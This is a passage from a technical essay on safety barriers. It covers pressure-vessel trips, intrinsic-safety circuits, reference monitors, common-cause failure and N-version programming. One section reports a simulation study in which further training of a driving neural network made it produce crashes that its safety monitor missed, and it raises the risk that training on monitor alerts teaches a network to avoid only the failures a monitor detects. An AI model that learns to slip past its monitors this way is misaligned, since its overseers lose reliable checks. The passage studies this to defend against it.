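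Estimates of the worst case can also be wrong. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reports that the flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. CERN had to reassess the failure and modify its protection. For the vessel, the figure of 0.2 bar a second therefore needs its own evidence, such as a trial with the heater stuck at full power, and a margin for conditions the trial did not reproduce.

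### A safe state exists and the barrier can reach it

A barrier that shuts a system down may replace one danger with another if the system has no safe state or can stay in one only briefly. Switching the heater off makes the vessel safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so G-VATL's fuel warnings and Flight 903's displays had to keep working during the emergency.

Reaching a safe state can itself be dangerous. Sakharov argues that safety at the LHC depends on the transitions between conditions as well as on the conditions themselves. The accelerator's magnets store energy on the order of 10 gigajoules. They hold this energy only while they carry current, so removing the current releases it. The LHC therefore needs equipment to extract the energy in a controlled way, and relief systems for the helium that cools the magnets.

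Engineers therefore have to show that the barrier can bring the system to the safe state from every condition in which it may have to act, including start-up, cleaning and a power cut, and that it needs no help from the equipment that has just failed. At ATLAS, one of the LHC's large experiments, a dedicated safety system can put the detector's equipment into a safe state independently of the normal control system. For the vessel, engineers can show this independence with a test in which the trip cuts the heat while the controller is still commanding full power.

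### Nothing can bypass, alter or disable the barrier

In computer security, a reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt to use protected data. The standard requirements are that it is always invoked, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) gives similar definitions for a security monitor. "Non-bypassable" means that a component cannot get around the monitor, even through lower-level mechanisms. "Tamper proof" means that the system controls who may modify the monitor's code, configuration and data. "Evaluatable" means that the security functions are simple enough for a mathematical proof.

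These requirements transfer well to a safety barrier, but they do not cover everything it needs. A reference monitor can usually keep a secret just by refusing a request, whereas a safety barrier may have to measure a physical process, act before a vessel bursts or find a safe way to stop a machine. Security engineers also make a stricter assumption about other software. Ammann notes that designers of security kernels assume that a malicious adversary wrote all the software outside the kernel. If the vessel's engineers assumed the same of the controller, they would have to show that it had no means of switching off the trip, not just that it was unlikely to do so by accident.

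Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a method for checking such claims in automated systems. The analyst lists every way in which a dangerous action could occur, then identifies who controls each step. A boundary is non-bypassable only if the action can occur at all and every way of causing it passes through the boundary. They also ask separately whether anyone can alter the boundary's rule, supply the inputs it accepts, disable it or go around it. For the vessel's trip, this gives four different attacks:

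- raise the pressure limit;
- feed the trip a false low reading;
- switch the trip off, for instance with a maintenance key;
- heat the vessel from another supply.

A locked cabinet around the trip would stop someone from changing the limit at the trip itself, but it would not protect against a second heater. If the controller's software can change the trip's limit through a maintenance connection, the two devices only appear to be separate.

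Wu and colleagues include updates, recovery procedures, emergency overrides and debugging tools among the possible routes, which are easy to miss because they do not appear in a diagram of normal operation. In a model of their own company's protocol, an action normally needed contributions from five separately controlled parts of the system, but someone who could replace a certificate, a digital credential, needed only three. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they leave open whether the protocol as deployed has other routes. The method also cannot guarantee that an analyst has found every hidden power. A proof that the barrier covers every route on a list does not cover routes missing from the list, so engineers also ask people outside the design team to look for them.

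Everything that could defeat the barrier through one of these routes belongs to the trusted base. For the vessel, this includes the sensor, the relay, the wiring, the key to the cabinet, the instrument that technicians use to calibrate the sensor, and the technicians. If a laptop can change the pressure limit, its software is part of the trusted base too.

The trusted base tends to grow. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that security kernels, which were supposed to make assessment easier, had become rather large, complex and unstructured. Size matters because the hardware gives a kernel unrestricted access to the machine. Klein (2014), in a paper on the seL4 operating-system kernel, notes that nothing can protect a system from faults in such a kernel, and that a single bug could cause arbitrary damage.

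The same difficulty arises in current attempts to use Linux in safety-related vehicle systems. In the presentation *Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux while minimizing expectations from upstream kernel*, Nvidia engineer Stoppa (2025) proposes adding mostly self-contained safety mechanisms to the kernel. These would carry the safety requirements, so most of the kernel would not have to meet the car industry's safety standard, and there would be much less code to assess. But the mechanisms sit inside the kernel, so the argument needs evidence that a bug elsewhere in the kernel cannot corrupt them undetected. Developers can also build the kernel without the mechanisms, so a safety case would have to show that the version in the vehicle contains them.

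### The barrier's own faults leave the system safe

Every barrier will eventually develop a fault, and designers can influence what happens then. A common method is to require a permit, a signal that must be present for the machine to keep running. When the barrier detects danger, it withdraws the permit and the machine stops. A cut cable or a dead power supply also removes the signal and stops the machine. Sakharov lists permits and interlocks among the constraints on beams, magnets and access to the tunnel at the LHC.

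The vessel's trip can work in the same way if its designers use an electric current to hold the relay closed. Engineers then go through the components one by one and ask what each possible fault would do:

| Fault in the trip | Effect on the vessel | When the plant finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply fails | Relay opens and heat goes off | At once |
| Sensor cable breaks | Heat goes off, if the trip treats a missing signal as danger | At once |
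| Sensor sticks at a low reading | Trip does not respond to high pressure | At the next test |
| Relay contacts weld together | Trip cannot cut the heat | At the next test |

The last two faults are the dangerous ones. A permit does not help when the barrier keeps sending it by mistake.

Two of Knight and Wika's rules deal with this problem at the sensor. In the surgical device, the coil currents must go to zero if the cameras cannot locate the magnet while it is moving, so losing sight of it counts as a danger. In the reactor, an instrument must show at least two counts a second before operators can withdraw a safety rod. A reading of zero might mean there are very few neutrons or the instrument is dead, and the rule prevents the operators from starting up until they know the instrument is working. A plant could do something similar with the vessel by requiring the pressure reading to rise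 as expected during the first minutes of each batch.

Permits also work only where stopping is safe. A barrier that has to keep coolant flowing needs a backup power supply or a cooling system that works without power, and the safety case needs evidence that the chosen option works.

### The barrier's action does no serious harm

The plant's engineers have to consider what happens both when the trip acts at the wrong time and when it acts correctly. Cutting the heat might let the liquid solidify in the pipes, so that workers have to open them and are exposed to the contents. An emergency brake can prevent a collision and still injure standing passengers. Engineers examine the barrier's action like any other hazard, starting from each state the system might be in when the barrier acts.

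Some ways of making a barrier more reliable increase the risk of spurious action. Littlewood and Rushby discuss protection systems with two channels, either of which can shut the equipment down. The second channel makes a missed demand less likely, but it may make an unwanted shutdown more likely, because a fault in either channel can cause one. Where a shutdown loses only a batch of product, that may be a good trade, and engineers can weigh the consequences of spurious actions against those of missed demands.

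Flight 903 shows why an average is not always enough for that comparison. Losing the displays for three seconds would probably have been a nuisance in level flight, but during a stall it could have affected whether the pilots recovered. For the vessel, the plant's operators would want to know whether the trip tends to act spuriously at a particular moment, such as when a closing valve sends a brief pressure pulse through the pipes, and what state the process is in then.

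### The barrier stays in service

A barrier that works when the safety case is written can be out of action a year later. Suppose technicians switch the vessel's trip off for eight hours a year to test it, and the heater stays on. The trip is then unavailable for 8 ÷ 8,760 = 0.0009 of the time. Even without any faults, that is almost twice the PFD of 0.0005 that the plant can accept. The plant can avoid this by testing only when the heater is off, or by installing a second trip that works during the test. It also needs a record of each time somebody disabled the trip, who allowed it, and who confirmed that it was working again.

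Frequent false alarms can disable the human part of a barrier even when the equipment is unchanged. In about the three months before the G-VATL incident, the airline's A340-600s reported fuel computer faults on 39 percent of flights. Airbus had traced these to a disagreement between two processors inside each computer and was working on a correction. The airline told its pilots they did not need to log an isolated fault if one reset cleared it. On the incident flight, one of the computers failed soon after take-off and the crew could not reset it. They continued with the other one and, according to Barnett, felt no additional concern because such problems had become routine.

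Modifications to the plant can undermine any of the claims. A more powerful heater leaves the trip too little time to act, a new liquid may produce its own heat, and a new remote connection may give the controller a way to change the pressure limit. These changes can all be made without any work on the trip, so a procedure that reviews the trip only when someone modifies it would miss them. The plant's operator has to keep a list of the facts about the vessel, heater and controller that the trip depends on, and check every proposed change against it.

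## What must be shown about the components on each side of the barrier?

A barrier argument still needs some claims about the component that causes the danger and about whatever the barrier protects, and how many depends on the barrier. An argument for a barrier that keeps electrical sparks away from flammable gas needs very few, and the international standard for such barriers, IEC 60079-11, expresses most of them as numbers an installer can check.

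### A worked example: the intrinsic safety barrier

Suppose the heated vessel holds a flammable solvent, and one of its pressure sensors sits where solvent vapour can collect. Two wires run from the sensor to a controller in the control room. If a fault there put mains voltage on the wires, a spark or hot component at the sensor could ignite the vapour. The plant therefore runs the wires through an intrinsic safety barrier, a small sealed unit in the control room that keeps the electrical energy that can reach the sensor too low to ignite the vapour.

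Here the contained part is the control room equipment. The protected part is the vapour, together with the sensor and cable inside it.

The barrier contains a fuse, a resistor and several Zener diodes, which conduct current to earth once the voltage across them exceeds a set value. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes such barriers, explains that when a fault pushes the voltage above that value, the extra current through the diodes blows the fuse. Until then, the diodes limit the voltage on the sensor's side and the resistor limits the current.

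For a barrier with a maximum output of 28 volts and a 300-ohm resistor, the limits are:

highest current = 28 ÷ 300 = 0.093 amps, or 93 milliamps

highest power = ¼ × 28 × 0.093 = 0.65 watts

The current is highest when the two wires touch, but the voltage between them is then zero, so the barrier delivers no power to the sensor. The sensor receives the most power when it takes half the maximum voltage and half the maximum current, which gives the factor of one quarter. IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), the current edition of the standard, gives the same formula for a source limited by a resistor. MASC's *Z-Series Shunt Zener Diode Safety Barriers*, a certificate for a range of commercial barriers, lists a model with exactly these values.

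The standard also contains tables of the currents that can ignite different gases. The 2006 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Explosive atmospheres* (2008), permits 180 milliamps for a 28-volt supply in group IIC, which covers the most easily ignited gases, such as hydrogen. With a safety factor of 1.5, the limit is 120 milliamps. The barrier's 93 milliamps is well within both limits, and 180 divided by 93 is 1.93, the safety factor on MASC's certificate.

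The main claim about the control room equipment is that its voltage never exceeds the maximum marked on the barrier, often 250 volts. The controller can run any software and fail in any way that keeps the voltage within this limit. Nobody has to estimate how often the controller fails, because assessors test the barrier's circuit as if the maximum voltage were always present. Brief surges above the maximum do not count, according to the testing company Intertek's summary of changes in the current edition.

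The claim can still be false if the same cabinet contains a 400-volt motor supply, because a loose wire could apply a voltage above the limit. Some equipment is safe only with a special low-voltage supply, and the 2006 edition requires an "X" on its label to warn installers of this extra condition. The plant then has to show that the supply voltage stays low.

**The barrier.** The standard defines levels of protection by the number of faults considered, and does not require a PFD. For the strictest level, "ia", the 2006 edition requires that the circuit cannot ignite the gas in normal operation, with any one fault, or with any two. The safety factor is 1.5 with up to one fault and 1 with two. Level "ib" covers one fault, and level "ic" covers only normal operation. Only faults in parts that meet the standard's construction rules are counted. Assessors also assume that all other parts fail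 in the worst possible combination.

The standard calls a component "infallible" when certain failures are so unlikely that assessors may ignore them. An infallible resistor can fail only by breaking the circuit, which stops the current. To qualify, it must handle 1.5 times the highest voltage and power it could face. A diode can fail by either breaking or shorting the circuit, so the barrier has at least two parallel diode paths. Under the current edition, assessors may assume that one entire path has failed, including its connections, but not both paths.

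The diodes also have to survive until the fuse blows. A 250-volt mains supply peaks at about 354 volts. If the fuse has a resistance of 10 ohms, the diodes may briefly have to carry 35 amps. The 2006 edition requires a test with five pulses of the calculated current, which may change the diodes' voltage by no more than 5 percent.

IEC has kept the barrier simple enough for this method. Assessors may not use a low failure rate as a reason to disregard a semiconductor's failure. In 2024, IEC also ruled that an adjustable resistor that reads its setting from memory counts as a programmable component, even if it does so only at start-up.

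R. Stahl, another barrier manufacturer, tells installers to check that the sensor tolerates the barrier's highest voltage and current, and that the sensor and cable together have no more capacitance and inductance than the barrier allows. Capacitance and inductance store energy, and the barrier cannot limit energy already stored in the sensor and cable. A broken wire could release that energy in a single spark.

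Kessel's *Aqualift F Comfort 400V*, a manual for a wastewater pumping unit that uses a 28-volt, 93-milliamp barrier, lists an allowed capacitance of 83 nanofarads for group IIC. The allowed inductance can be calculated from the 2006 edition's energy limit of 40 microjoules. An inductance *L* carrying a current *I* stores ½ × *L* × *I*² of energy. Multiplying the barrier's 93 milliamps by a safety factor of 1.5 gives 0.14 amps, so *L* can be at most 2 × 0.00004 ÷ 0.14², or about 4 millihenries. R. Stahl's *Intrinsic Safety Barrier* (2002) also lists a limit of 4 millihenries, for a 5-volt barrier that passes 100 milliamps.

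The 2006 edition includes a sample label for a sensor, which supplies typical limits. Suppose the plant connects this sensor with 300 metres of cable that has 200 picofarads and 1 microhenry per metre:

| Quantity | Barrier | Sensor and cable | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Passes at most 28 V | Sensor tolerates 28 V | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Current | Passes at most 93 mA | Sensor tolerates 250 mA | Yes |
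| Power | Passes at most 0.65 W | Sensor tolerates 1.3 W | Yes |
| Capacitance | Allows 83 nF | 1.2 nF + 60 nF = 61.2 nF | Yes |
| Inductance | Allows about 4 mH | 0.01 mH + 0.3 mH = 0.31 mH | Yes |

Capacitance sets the maximum cable length, which is (83 − 1.2) ÷ 0.2, or about 409 metres.

For this argument to work, the sensor only has to tolerate what the barrier passes and store little energy, even if it measures pressure incorrectly. But the sample label is for level "ib" and group IIB, which covers less easily ignited gases. The whole circuit therefore cannot be rated for protection against two faults or for use in hydrogen, even if the barrier alone could be.

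### What the contained part must not do

Accident frequency depends on how often the controller causes demands on the vessel's pressure trip, as well as on the trip's PFD. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on the demand rate and cannot assume that a demand is always present. They can estimate this limit from operating records, experience at similar plants and an analysis of the controller's possible failures.

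IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 do not allow a company to claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A lower failure rate would be in the range of SIL 1, so a company can claim it only if engineers design and assess the control system as a safety system, with the evidence that SIL 1 requires.

Even if the vessel's controller has run for 30 years without a dangerous failure, the engineers must assume that it will place 0.0876 demands a year on the trip. If the tolerable rupture frequency is 0.0001 a year, the trip's PFD can be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.0876 = 0.0011, or one failure in about 880 demands. Demands from other causes, such as a blocked outlet, make the requirement stricter.

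The limit sets only the lowest failure rate that engineers may assume. If the records show a higher rate, such as a dangerous failure every two years, the engineers have to use that rate instead.

IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction engineers can claim for an ordinary control system that acts as a barrier itself. When residue blocks the vessel's outlet, for example, the controller may detect the rising pressure and turn down the heat before the trip has to act. The engineers can claim that this reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most, and they can claim no reduction when the controller caused the overheating.

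The other claim about the contained part is that its failures stay within the barrier's design basis. For the trip, this means the controller cannot heat the vessel faster than the designers assumed, or cause harm without raising the pressure. The controller also must not be able to bypass or alter the trip.

These claims are easiest to support when they depend on a physical limit. If the heating element cannot deliver more than 50 kilowatts, no software update can make it deliver 60. A limit in the controller's software is much weaker evidence, because the engineers could not vouch for that software. The intrinsic safety barrier needs so little evidence about the control room because its main condition, a maximum voltage, is a physical limit.

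### What the protected part must withstand

A barrier rarely stops all of the harmful effect. The intrinsic safety barrier lets through up to 28 volts, and the vessel's pressure keeps rising briefly after the trip acts. Engineers must therefore show that the protected part can survive what gets past the barrier.

The vessel's steel withstands 12 bar, and the pressure can rise by 1 bar between the trip limit being reached and the heating's effect ending, so the limit can be at most 11 bar. If corrosion reduces the steel's strength to 11.4 bar, the highest safe limit falls to 10.4 bar. The trip is as reliable as before, but it may now act too late. The evidence for the barrier argument therefore includes inspections of the steel and, if repeated high pressure could fatigue the metal, a count of past demands.

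A small change can break such a claim. The sensor in the solvent vapour tolerates exactly 28 volts, and a technician might replace it with a model that measures pressure better but tolerates only 24. The new sensor would work normally, and nobody would notice the mismatch until a fault in the control room raised the voltage.

The protected part must also tolerate the barrier's effect on normal operation. Sensors of this type often run on a 24-volt supply and draw up to 20 milliamps. At that current, the barrier's resistor drops 6 volts, leaving 18 for the sensor and cable. If the sensor needs 20 volts, it will not work reliably even without a fault.

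When the barrier acts, it may stop the service altogether, as when a blown fuse cuts off the sensor. Under the 2006 edition, the barrier's construction must prevent anyone from repairing the components on which safety depends, so the plant may have to replace the whole unit. Until then, the controller must run without that pressure reading or shut the process down.

Equipment elsewhere may also depend on the service. Suppose the vessel supplies hot solvent to a second unit, which can run for only ten minutes without it. Before relying on the trip, the plant's operators must show that the second unit can reach its own safe state within ten minutes. If the trip acts spuriously once a year, the second unit must be able to reach that state once a year without harm.

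### A PFD describes a barrier and its demands together

A barrier usually handles some demands better than others. Its overall PFD is the average of its failure probabilities for each kind of demand, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If the mix of demands changes, the PFD can change even though the barrier stays the same.

Suppose the vessel can overheat slowly, or quickly because it is nearly empty. The trip fails on one slow demand in 10,000. On fast demands, its sensor sometimes responds too late, and it fails on one in 100. The plant then installs new control software that prevents most slow overheating but causes slightly more fast overheating:

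| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Slow demands per year | 0.192 | 0.008 |
| Fast demands per year | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| All demands per year | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Overall PFD of the trip | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| Ruptures per year | 0.0001 | 0.00012 |

The new software causes only a tenth as many demands, but the vessel ruptures more often. If the engineers kept using the old PFD of 0.0005, they would calculate 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001 ruptures a year, which is a twelfth of the true rate. They would not see the problem in the plant's log of demands either if it recorded only the total, because the total has fallen.

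A supplier's PFD for a trip is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind or mix of demands. A test that raises the pressure slowly every time measures how well the trip handles slow demands, but it gives little information about the demands that cause most of the ruptures in this example.

### How further training can weaken a monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this can happen when the controller is a neural network that learns to drive. Car makers often improve such networks with further training. The monitor's success rate depends on which failures the controller produces. Terrosi and colleagues therefore called it an "illusory" solution to measure the controller's failure rate and the monitor's success rate separately, multiply them, and keep the monitor's figure when the controller is replaced.

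The study used CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars. The network controlled the car directly from its sensor data. A separate safety monitor, which contained no machine learning, used LiDAR (laser distance measurements) to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed. It triggered emergency braking if the car was too close to an object to stop safely.

The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips. The trips combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. First they ran each version without the monitor and recorded any crash. Then they replayed the trip with the monitor but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor had been free to brake throughout, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same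 hazard.

The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented, which is 1 minus its PFD. With twice the normal number of other vehicles on the road, the results were:

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
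| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 was the safest driver on its own, with 26 percent fewer crashes than version 2. But when both ran with the monitor, version 5 crashed 18 percent more often than version 2. The monitor prevented 60 percent of version 5's crashes, and it would have had to prevent about 66 percent to keep the car as safe as it had been with version 2.

If version 5 had only eliminated failures that the monitor could prevent from causing crashes, the crash rate with the monitor would have stayed the same. That rate rose, so version 5 must have caused more crashes per kilometre of the kind that the monitor could not prevent.

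The pattern was similar at all four traffic levels, although the difference was smaller in normal traffic (0.125 crashes per kilometre against 0.120). Averaged over the four levels, version 5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Someone who assumed the monitor's coverage had not changed since version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

These numbers do not apply to real cars. The simulated car was still crashing every few kilometres when the experiment ended, and all five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues said the result proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is. That possibility is enough to undermine a safety argument that assumes constant coverage without evidence. The monitor made every version of the network safer, so the experiment is no reason to remove it.

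The simulation also left out harm that the monitor could cause. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of the time steps in which the car was safe. With ten steps a second, that averages one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds, although some of these probably belonged to the same event. A real car that braked hard each time would risk being hit from behind. Further training could make this worse if the network learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but the monitor interrupted by braking.

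Research on monitors for machine learning has since continued. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys monitors for components that interpret sensor data. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes how to train a monitor for a particular component. The monitor receives the same inputs as the component and predicts how risky the component's output is, and a high risk can trigger a switch to a backup system. This work is about how to build a good monitor, not whether a fixed monitor stays effective as the network changes. A monitor trained on one network's errors may be especially sensitive to such changes, so its developers would need to retest it with each new version of the network.

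Terrosi and colleagues also asked whether using the monitor's alerts to train the network would reduce coverage further. The network might then learn to avoid the failures that the monitor can detect but not the ones it misses.

### Reassessment after a change

How much work a change requires depends on how the argument describes the demands. With the intrinsic safety barrier, the plant can replace the controller and all its software without repeating the assessment, as long as nothing in the control room can exceed the maximum voltage. A change on the other side may matter more. If the plant moves the sensor and extends the cable from 300 to 450 metres, the capacitance rises to 91.2 nanofarads, above the limit of 83.

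For the vessel's trip, engineers can keep a separate failure probability for each kind of demand and, after a software update, check whether any kind has become more frequent. If none has, and the trip handles each kind as well as before, ruptures cannot have become more frequent. In the example, this check would have revealed the rise in fast demands from 0.008 to 0.012 a year.

A more cautious method is to assume that every demand is fast, the hardest kind for the trip to handle. The new software causes 0.02 demands a year, and the trip fails on one fast demand in 100, so the calculated rupture frequency is at most 0.0002 a year. That is twice the target, so the trip needs a faster sensor, but the result no longer depends on the mix of slow and fast demands.

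Both methods require a complete list of the kinds of demand, which is difficult to produce for a car in traffic. Terrosi and colleagues point out that further training also leaves engineers no record of the network's changes to use in verifying the new version. They conclude that developers have to assess the network and the monitor together, by measurement, every time the network changes. This takes much more work than testing the two separately, and it removes part of the barrier argument's advantage.

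## What if the barrier and the rest of the system fail together?

Multiplying the demand rate by the barrier's PFD gives the right accident frequency only if whatever caused the demand has left the barrier working. Suppose the heated vessel's trip and controller share a pressure sensor, and once in 500 years it sticks at a low reading and the vessel bursts. Engineers have to add such causes to the formula:

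accident frequency = demand rate × PFD + frequency of causes that create a demand and also disable the barrier

With 0.2 demands a year and a PFD of 0.0005, the first part is 0.0001 ruptures a year, which already equals the target of one in 10,000 years. The shared sensor adds 0.002 a year. The total is then 21 times the target, and a better relay in the trip would make almost no difference.

### Causes that two barriers share

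Adding a second barrier helps less than expected if one cause can disable both. The vessel with a trip (PFD 0.02) and a relief valve (PFD 0.025) met its target because the two PFDs multiply to 0.0005. Now suppose that 5 percent of the trip's failures have a cause that also jams the valve. The joint PFD becomes:

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.025 = 0.001 + 0.000475 ≈ 0.0015

That is three times the budget, and the vessel bursts about once in 3,400 years. Buying a better valve cannot solve this, because even a valve that never failed for any other reason would leave a joint PFD of 0.001. If the plant cuts the shared fraction to 1 percent, the joint PFD falls to 0.0007, and the valve's own PFD must also improve to 0.015 for the vessel to meet its target.

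The plant therefore has to look for whatever the trip and the valve have in common:

| What they share | How one cause disables both |
|---|---|
| Connection to the vessel | Residue blocks the short pipe that leads to both the trip's sensor and the valve |
| Power | A voltage surge welds the trip's relay and burns out the valve's motor, if the valve has one |
| Location | A hard frost freezes the sensor's pipe and the valve's outlet |
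| Maintenance | A technician sets both with a test gauge that reads 2 bar too low, so both act too late |
| Requirements | Both designers relied on a document that overstated the strength of the steel |
| Designers | Two engineers with the same training both overlooked how fast a nearly empty vessel heats up |

The plant can give each barrier its own pipe, power supply and technician, and place the barriers far enough apart that one event cannot reach more than one of them. In 2011, a flood at the Fukushima nuclear plant reached several emergency generators. Two identical trips would protect against a worn relay in one of them, but not against a mistake in their design. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants therefore often use differently designed channels, each a complete protection system that can shut the plant down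 by itself, using its own inputs.

Even a carefully duplicated system can have a part that exists in only one design. Airbus flight control computers use different software designs to guard against design faults. But in October 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor method for filtering false spikes out of a sensor's data. Littlewood and Rushby note that this filtering software had no differently designed backup.

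They also class the fuel emergency on the Airbus G-VATL as essentially a common-cause failure. The same mistaken assumption about how to judge a fuel computer's health affected both the fuel computers and the warning computer. A monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have depended on a different assumption and could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

### An experiment with 27 programs

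In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped that separate development would prevent shared design faults. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without contacting each other, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs can be more reliable than one excellent program. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

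Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and they were not allowed to discuss the task with each other.

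Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every student got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the reference, or if the program crashed.

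Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

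Knight and Leveson also published how often each Virginia program failed together with each Californian one. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the number to expect under independence, and three of the pairs show how much the result can vary:

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
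| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so using it as a backup for program 8 would not have prevented any failures. Programs 6 and 22 each failed much more often, but they failed together only 15 times in a million. Nobody could have predicted this from the programs' individual failure rates.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some students tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of geometry, not to the specification. The student with the most experience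 of real-time programming also made several of the same mistakes as other students.

The programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications and did not prove N-version programming useless. It did show that one cannot assume programs fail independently, even when their developers never talk to each other.

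*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages from the same specification. Shape of Code reports that in Pascal, two or more programs failed together on 426 of a million inputs, when independence would have given about 6. The corresponding numbers were 424 and 57 for Python, and 424 and 6 for Rust. The number of joint failures was almost the same in each language, so changing the language was not an effective way to make the programs fail differently.

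### Why hard cases make separate designs fail together

If a design fault makes a program fail on a particular demand, the program will fail in the same way every time that demand recurs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that the failures are still random in practice, because nobody knows which demand will come next. Each program has a set of demands that it handles wrongly, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that a demand belongs to that set. Two programs fail together when a demand belongs to both sets.

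The sets tend to overlap because some demands are harder than others. Let θA(x) be the chance that a channel built by team A fails on demand x, and θB(x) the same for team B. On any one demand, the teams' mistakes may be independent, so that the chance of a joint failure is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over all demands, however, the result is:

joint PFD = PFD of A × PFD of B + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is positive, B is more likely to fail if A has failed, because the demand was probably a hard one.

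The vessel's demands show how large this term can be. In the earlier example, 96 percent of demands were slow and 4 percent fast, and the trip missed far more of the fast ones. Suppose the plant adds a second trip, and can choose between one with the same weakness and one that measures something else and copes well with fast heating:

| | Fails on slow demands | Fails on fast demands | Overall PFD | Joint PFD with the first trip |
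|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | – |
| Second trip, same weakness | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000004 |
| Second trip, different weakness | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.00000009 |

Multiplying the overall PFDs gives 0.00000025 in both cases. If the two trips share the same weakness, the true figure is 16 times higher. If their weaknesses differ, the covariance is negative and they fail together less often than independent trips would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also describes this possibility. This is a good reason to base the channels of a protection system on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

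For real software, engineers rarely know the covariance. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety argument meant to get around this. The reasoning was that the PFDs claimed for both channels were so pessimistic that their product must be too. Zhao and colleagues know of no rigorous way to show that the pessimism outweighs the dependence. It might not in the vessel example. If both trips with the same weakness were half as likely to fail as claimed on every kind of demand, their joint PFD would be 0.000001, still four times the product of the claimed figures.

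### When one channel may be free of faults

The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England led to a different approach. Either of its two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel's software has about 100,000 lines, partly because it also tests the channel's hardware and manages its spare components. The original requirement was a PFD of 0.0001. Littlewood and colleagues report that the regulator later accepted 0.001, after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

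The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler than the primary. Littlewood worked on the assessment in the early 1990s. Nobody could credibly claim that the primary software had no faults, but the secondary channel was simple enough that it might have none. Littlewood and Rushby later worked out how an assessor could use that possibility.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel B is "perfect" if it would never fail dangerously because of its design, however long it ran. This is stricter than matching a specification, since the specification may be wrong. Assessors cannot be certain that B is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it is not. On any demand there are four possibilities:

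| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | System works | System works |
| A fails | System works | System may fail |

The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still handle the demand correctly, but Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that it always fails when A does. This gives an upper limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

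Let pA be A's PFD and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its designers finished it, and it does not vary from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that B contains a fault does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply:

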